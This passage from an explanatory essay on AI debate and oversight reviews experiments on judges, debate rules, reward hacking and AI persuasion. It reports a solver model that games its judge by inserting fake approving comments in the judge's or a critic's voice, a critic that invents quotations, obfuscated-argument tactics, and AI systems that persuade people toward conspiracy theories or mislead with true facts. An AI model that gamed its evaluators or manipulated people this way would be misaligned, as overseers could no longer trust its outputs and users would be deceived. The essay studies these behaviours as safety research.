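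This is good evidence that a scorer without a formal guarantee can be strict and still leave plenty of true conclusions within reach. However, people could tell how well the verifier was doing because experts can grade competition proofs in a reasonable time. It would be much harder to find out whether the verifier kept missing the same kind of mistake in hundreds of research papers, each in a narrow specialty.

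### Which questions stay within reach

Most arguments outside mathematics combine steps that a program can check with steps that it can't. In the network for treatment A, Lean could verify that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, once someone has defined "a better chance" properly. Another program could compare the recovery figures with the hospital's records. But someone who knows how the doctors chose treatments has to judge whether patients with the same grade were otherwise alike, as the argument assumes, and the argument is no more reliable than that judgment.

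Strict rules therefore work best where people agree on the definitions and only a few judgements remain, each with direct evidence. Theorems and claims that a program meets a precise specification fit this description. Claims about what a film review implies fit it badly when the evidence is spread over a whole page. Longer arguments and rebuttals in the expert's own words might still allow debates to reach correct conclusions about some of these claims.

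It is harder to establish whether an AI system would behave as its developers intend, largely because the intended behaviour is hard to define. A formal proof could show that a system meets a written description of safe conduct, if anyone managed to construct such a proof for a system of that size. People would still have to decide whether the description leaves out something they care about. That decision depends on Barstad's softer arguments, for which no checker like Lean's exists.

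## Do written rules stop misleading arguments in experiments?

Where no program can check an argument, written rules have to work even when debaters are trying to win. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes an early search for such rules at OpenAI in 2019, in which people played the AI systems. Two debaters who understood a physics puzzle argued before a judge who didn't. One was honest and the other defended a wrong answer. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the debaters argue over whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts.

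Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Unstructured exchanges of messages didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team therefore looked for the tactic that had won, wrote a rule against it and ran more debates.

### The tactics that won and the rules against them

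By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had a list of tactics and remedies. These are the main ones:

| How the dishonest debater won | The rule against it |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering away from the weak point | Debaters make separate claims and object to each other's. Each new round is about one disputed objection, and the last round decides the winner. |
| Making true claims that together suggest something false | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
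| Using an ambiguous phrase in whichever sense suits the moment | Debaters can question a copy of their opponent saved at the time of the statement. |
| Returning to the same question again and again | Choosing the topic of the next round costs a small part of the score. |
| Claiming too much certainty | Debaters earn a score for the accuracy of their probabilities instead of a win or a loss. |

Some of these rules fixed problems that earlier rules had caused. Once each round had to focus on a single claim, an honest debater could no longer object to the impression that several true claims gave together. The 250-character limit on arguments also made ambiguity more useful.

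In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, for example, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. The iceberg does displace more water if "the iceberg" means only the ice. But water spills only if the ice and the air together displace more than before, and they don't. The debater switched between these meanings, using "the iceberg" for the ice alone when the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and for the ice and the air when the opponent attacked the claim about spilling.

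Cross-examination blocks this. The opponent asks the saved copy which meaning it was using, and the copy has no information about which step the opponent will attack. Either answer makes one of the steps false. If several copies give different answers, the opponent can quote those answers to the judge. Since nobody can copy a person, Barnes and colleagues proposed that a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point could answer instead.

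None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for them in terms of logic. To defend a false conclusion $F$, a debater picks a statement $A$ that nobody can easily settle and makes two claims:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

If $A$ is true, only the second claim is false, and if $A$ is false, only the first is. An opponent who can't tell whether $A$ is true has to guess which claim to attack, and the dishonest debater can split either claim again in the same way.

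As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build a misleading argument of this kind for every physics question they had studied. They found no rule that would exclude these arguments and keep the honest ones, because honest arguments could also be long and fail if any one step failed. A diagram of one honest argument had around 30 steps with less than half of it filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

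Barstad's comparison with magicians fits the tactics in the table fairly well, since a few rules block a few tricks. It doesn't fit obfuscated arguments, which can mislead a judge without exploiting any quirk of human judgement, because almost every step looks right and is right.

It is hard to tell how much each rule helped. Barnes and colleagues gave up statistical comparisons to try new rules faster, and neither post reports the judges' accuracy with and without a given rule.

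### Quotations that a program verifies

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did measure accuracy, on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Most of the 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted passages that matched the story word for word, so the judge knew that these were genuine and that anything else might be a lie.

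The judge gave each of two answers a probability and decided after every round whether to continue. The judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the final probability for the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The first term is a *strictly proper* score, which means that judges can expect the highest score by reporting exactly what they believe. A judge who is 80% sure of an answer expects −0.72 from reporting 80%, −0.92 from reporting 95% and −1 from reporting 50%.

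The second term gives the judge a reason to stop when another round is unlikely to help. If the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, one more round must raise that to about 83% to make up for the penalty. Debaters were scored on the logarithm of the judge's probability for their own answer, without the penalty, because it would have encouraged a losing debater to lose quickly.

For comparison, some judges questioned a single expert, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The consultant had as much space per round as two debaters combined. Michael and colleagues also ran both setups with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

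| Experts | Judge's accuracy with two debaters | Judge's accuracy with one consultant |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Human debate and human consultancy used the same quotation rule, so the rule can't explain the ten-point difference between them. The presence of an opponent in debate probably explains it, although the consultancies started later in the year and the group of participants had changed somewhat.

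The quotation rule stopped people from forging evidence, but not from misleading the judge. Human consultants quoted more new text than debaters did, 402 characters per round against 362, and the dishonest ones still fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater hadn't used some important passage. There were only about 25 mistakes in each format, so these percentages are rough.

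The judge's score didn't prevent overconfidence either. A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Human debates averaged −0.89, but human consultancies averaged −1.24, even though judges were right in 74% of the consultancies. The length penalty accounts for only about 0.15 of that 1.24-point loss. Most of the loss came from judges who were confident and wrong, since a judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer loses 6.6 points.

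The results for GPT-4 mainly show that a 2023 model was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

Other experiments from this period gave mixed results. Reviewing them in a 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues write that the first debates on these reading questions, which had one or two turns, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A 2024 paper led by Kenton had more mixed findings on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Both 2024 papers tested whether debate helps judges, and neither compared training runs under different rules.

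AI judges may need an opponent more than human judges do, because they are poor at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight designs for an AI judge on clinical notes, comparing each altered note with a clean version. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the note contained added or changed facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it omitted some. A quotation rule addresses added or changed facts, which these judges already catch.

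### A judge with written rules, under pressure from training

The people in these experiments had a limited number of debates to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues tested their judge much harder by training a model to win. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems itself, and its weights stayed fixed during training. The model being trained, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

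The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the second, a copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided. In the third, the solver could also reply to the critic. A separate run replaced the judge with the answer key to show roughly how much the model could improve with a perfect reward.

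The judge's instructions included several rules about what should count:

- Only the solver's original final answer matters.
- The judge should ignore persuasive language.
- A solution may use standard undergraduate results without proof, but it counts as wrong if it cites an advanced result without proving it.
- When there is a critic, the judge should remember that the critic has to look for flaws even in a correct solution.

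Like one of Barstad's templates, the rule about advanced results rejects an argument for its form, whether or not the conclusion is true. The rule exists because a solver might invent a theorem.

#### Measuring how much the verdict still means

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. If the judge accepts $a$ correct and $b$ wrong solutions, and rejects $c$ wrong and $d$ correct ones, the coefficient is

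$$\frac{ac - bd}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+d)(b+c)}}.$$

An example shows why they didn't rely on the reward. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct both before and after some training.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |

The reward has risen by 0.26 only because the model has become more convincing, as it solves no more problems than before. The judge's verdict is now much less informative. Kenton and colleagues call a falling coefficient *reward hacking*, the usual term for earning a reward by exploiting its faults.

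#### What the solver learned without a critic

Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily as the solver learned to use confident language, skip steps and declare problems flawed. It also learned to add comments that approved of its own solution in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

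One problem is about a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile, while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed and wonders which letters remain and in what order the secretary will type them. The solver reasoned that any subset of the first seven letters could remain and that letter 9 would come first after lunch, which gives $2^7 = 128$ possible orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k + 2$ possibilities for letter 9, so the correct number is

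$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

The solution also included a claim that "Bob", the critic, could find no flaws, though this setup had no critic. The judge had been instructed to ignore persuasive language, but it still called the reasoning sound and accepted 128.

These habits carried over easily to new problems. The gap between the solver's reward in training and its reward on problems outside the training set was smaller when it learned from the judge than when it learned from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's exploitable errors may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. That supports Barstad's premise that errors of judgement follow patterns, but it also means a solver can learn a pattern on a few problems and use it on many.

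#### What changed with a critic

With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the same habits, though it still took shortcuts. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver alone and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge and the key. The statistics overstate how certain this gain is, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy held up after the peak, since developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

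The critic mattered more when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The solver working alone then hacked the judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply slowed it further. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge.

However, the critic arguing before the weaker judge often won by bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. Michael and colleagues' quotation rule would have exposed the invented quotations, since a program can check them against the solution, but the rule wouldn't have caught a false claim about what the problem meant.

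### The rules or the opponent

The judge's instructions included the rule about advanced results and the order to ignore persuasive language both with and without a critic, so these rules can't explain why debate did better. The experiment shows that the rules weren't enough on their own, but it doesn't show that they are useless, since Kenton and colleagues never removed them.

The critic seems to have caused the improvement, and it had to learn alongside the solver. Preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn, or with draws allowed, did no better than the solver alone. Slower learning may also have helped. For stability, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. This could have delayed some of the hacking, but it wouldn't obviously raise the peak or remove the fake comments from the solutions.

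Instructions to the debaters had even less effect than instructions to the judge. The usual prompt told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions. But the critic received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so by late in training it rarely conceded. It behaved the same way under another prompt that asked only for the best case against the solver.

The reward could also override the prompt in favour of the truth. When the prompt told the solver to give wrong but convincing answers, the solver learned in training to ignore this instruction too, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak.

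One written rule, a word limit on critiques, did affect the reward and was important. In preliminary runs without it, the critic's messages grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues then deducted points for critiques over 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training would by default teach the players to hack the judge without some restriction on them. However, a critic with 100 words can't always explain a subtle mistake. The gain came from a trained opponent working under a word limit, so the experiment doesn't show how much the opponent and the limit each contributed.

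Kenton and colleagues tested another restriction, requiring a solver working without a critic to write numbered steps of limited length and deducting points for breaking the format. Accuracy peaked lower than with free text and then fell faster, although they had expected small steps to be easier to judge. They suspect that keeping to the format took effort away from the mathematics.

This is evidence against the idea that small steps make an argument safe, but it doesn't test Barstad's scheme. The judge saw all the steps together and gave one verdict on the final answer, so nobody reviewed a step separately from the argument it supported. Nobody searched for contradictory conclusions either.

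The results may not carry over to other subjects. Mathematics has clear right answers, and the judge was closely related to the model it judged. Training a critic to convince the judge of the true verdict was also slow, even though the answer key guided the training and the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which solvers became more accurate but critics learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. That experiment limited the length of the model's reasoning and used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training.

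### Persuading people in either direction

Barstad's test for wiggle room would reward one AI system for convincing the same reviewers of each answer in turn. In the nearest experiments so far, different people hear each side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI system then argued for or against it. The researchers fact-checked the theories and judged about nine in ten to be false.

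| Model and instructions | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to lie | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, free to lie | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

People rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first two rows, the false side was about as persuasive as the true side, so a score based on how far people moved would have left a lot of room for misleading conclusions to win. In the third row, the AI was less than half as persuasive when arguing for the theory as when arguing against it. One sentence in the instructions reduced the false side's effect by about two thirds and barely reduced the true side's.

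This is the best evidence here that a rule about content can favour the truth. However, the rule was an instruction rather than a scoring restriction, and the model had no reward for breaking it. Training can quickly override such an instruction, as it did with Kenton and colleagues' critic. Costello and colleagues also recruited a separate group for each row.

Their participants' ratings would have made a poor scoring function. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and saw the two sides as equally unbiased. This may partly be because they had picked theories that already seemed plausible to them.

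Chatbots can also shift voters toward either side. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that in experiments in four countries, chatbots often moved opposing voters' preferences by ten percentage points or more, mainly by making many factual claims, not all of them accurate.

However, a model may not argue equally well for both sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reran debates after letting the other model choose its side, and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the same is true in Barstad's test, wiggle room would look smaller than it is, because the AI would argue less well against its own view. Rewarding the system for its score on both sides is meant to remove that difference.

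The amount a persuader can write also matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the human experts chose the issue, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In a final study, AI systems were more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at raising real charity donations.

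The AI's advantage seems to have come from producing more information faster. After coaching, expert humans could tie with an AI that had to write messages at human speed and length. Like the word limit in debate training, this suggests that limiting how much a persuader can write removes a source of persuasive power. Such a limit also weakens arguments for true conclusions, and the study compared persuaders, so it doesn't show whether people's beliefs would become more accurate.

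### Misleading people with true statements

A rule against false statements still lets debaters disclose facts selectively, and so do the payoffs that theorists have designed. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark of how language models slant true facts, draws on psychologists' work on *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Lying with Truths* (2026) describes AI agents that arrange genuine evidence so that other agents reach a false conclusion.

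Persuaders who are free to lie seldom mislead without also making false statements. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) looked for false and misleading statements by human and AI persuaders in 3,563 conversations. Only 51, or 1.4%, contained a misleading statement but no false one. This low rate doesn't show that a reliable rule against false statements would deal with nearly all misleading conversations, because nothing in the task discouraged lying. A debater who loses points for falsehoods has a reason to learn to mislead without them.

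Designers might then add a rule against misleading statements, but judges would struggle to apply it. In the same study, raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Their agreement was 0.36 on one measure and 0.44 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A training reward based on these ratings would be very noisy, and a debater could learn to exploit the noise.

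Costello and colleagues' accurate persuader falls in between. It still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, but about 6% of its checkable claims were plainly false, down from 23% without the rule. A conversation contained about 12 checkable claims, so this averages a little under one false claim per conversation. The remaining effect could have come from those false claims, from a slanted choice of true ones, or both.

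### The comparison that is missing

To find out what a scoring restriction does, researchers would have to change it while keeping the debaters, judge and questions the same. Irving and colleagues did this in 2018 when they made the liar commit to a digit, but their debaters revealed pixels instead of writing arguments. Ought applied a looser and a stricter threshold to the same human judgements, but only after people had finished writing the arguments, so nobody could adapt to the stricter one. None of the experiments described here that used arguments in words both varied the restriction alone and trained debaters to beat each version.

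Such an experiment could train several copies of one model with the same judge, each under a different rule, such as free text with a word limit, verified quotations, or a short list of templates. Each copy would then argue for both answers to questions it hadn't seen in training. Researchers would count how often the right answer earned a high score, how often the wrong one did, and how often both did (Barstad's wiggle room). Training each copy twice, with and without an opposing debater, would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the opponent.
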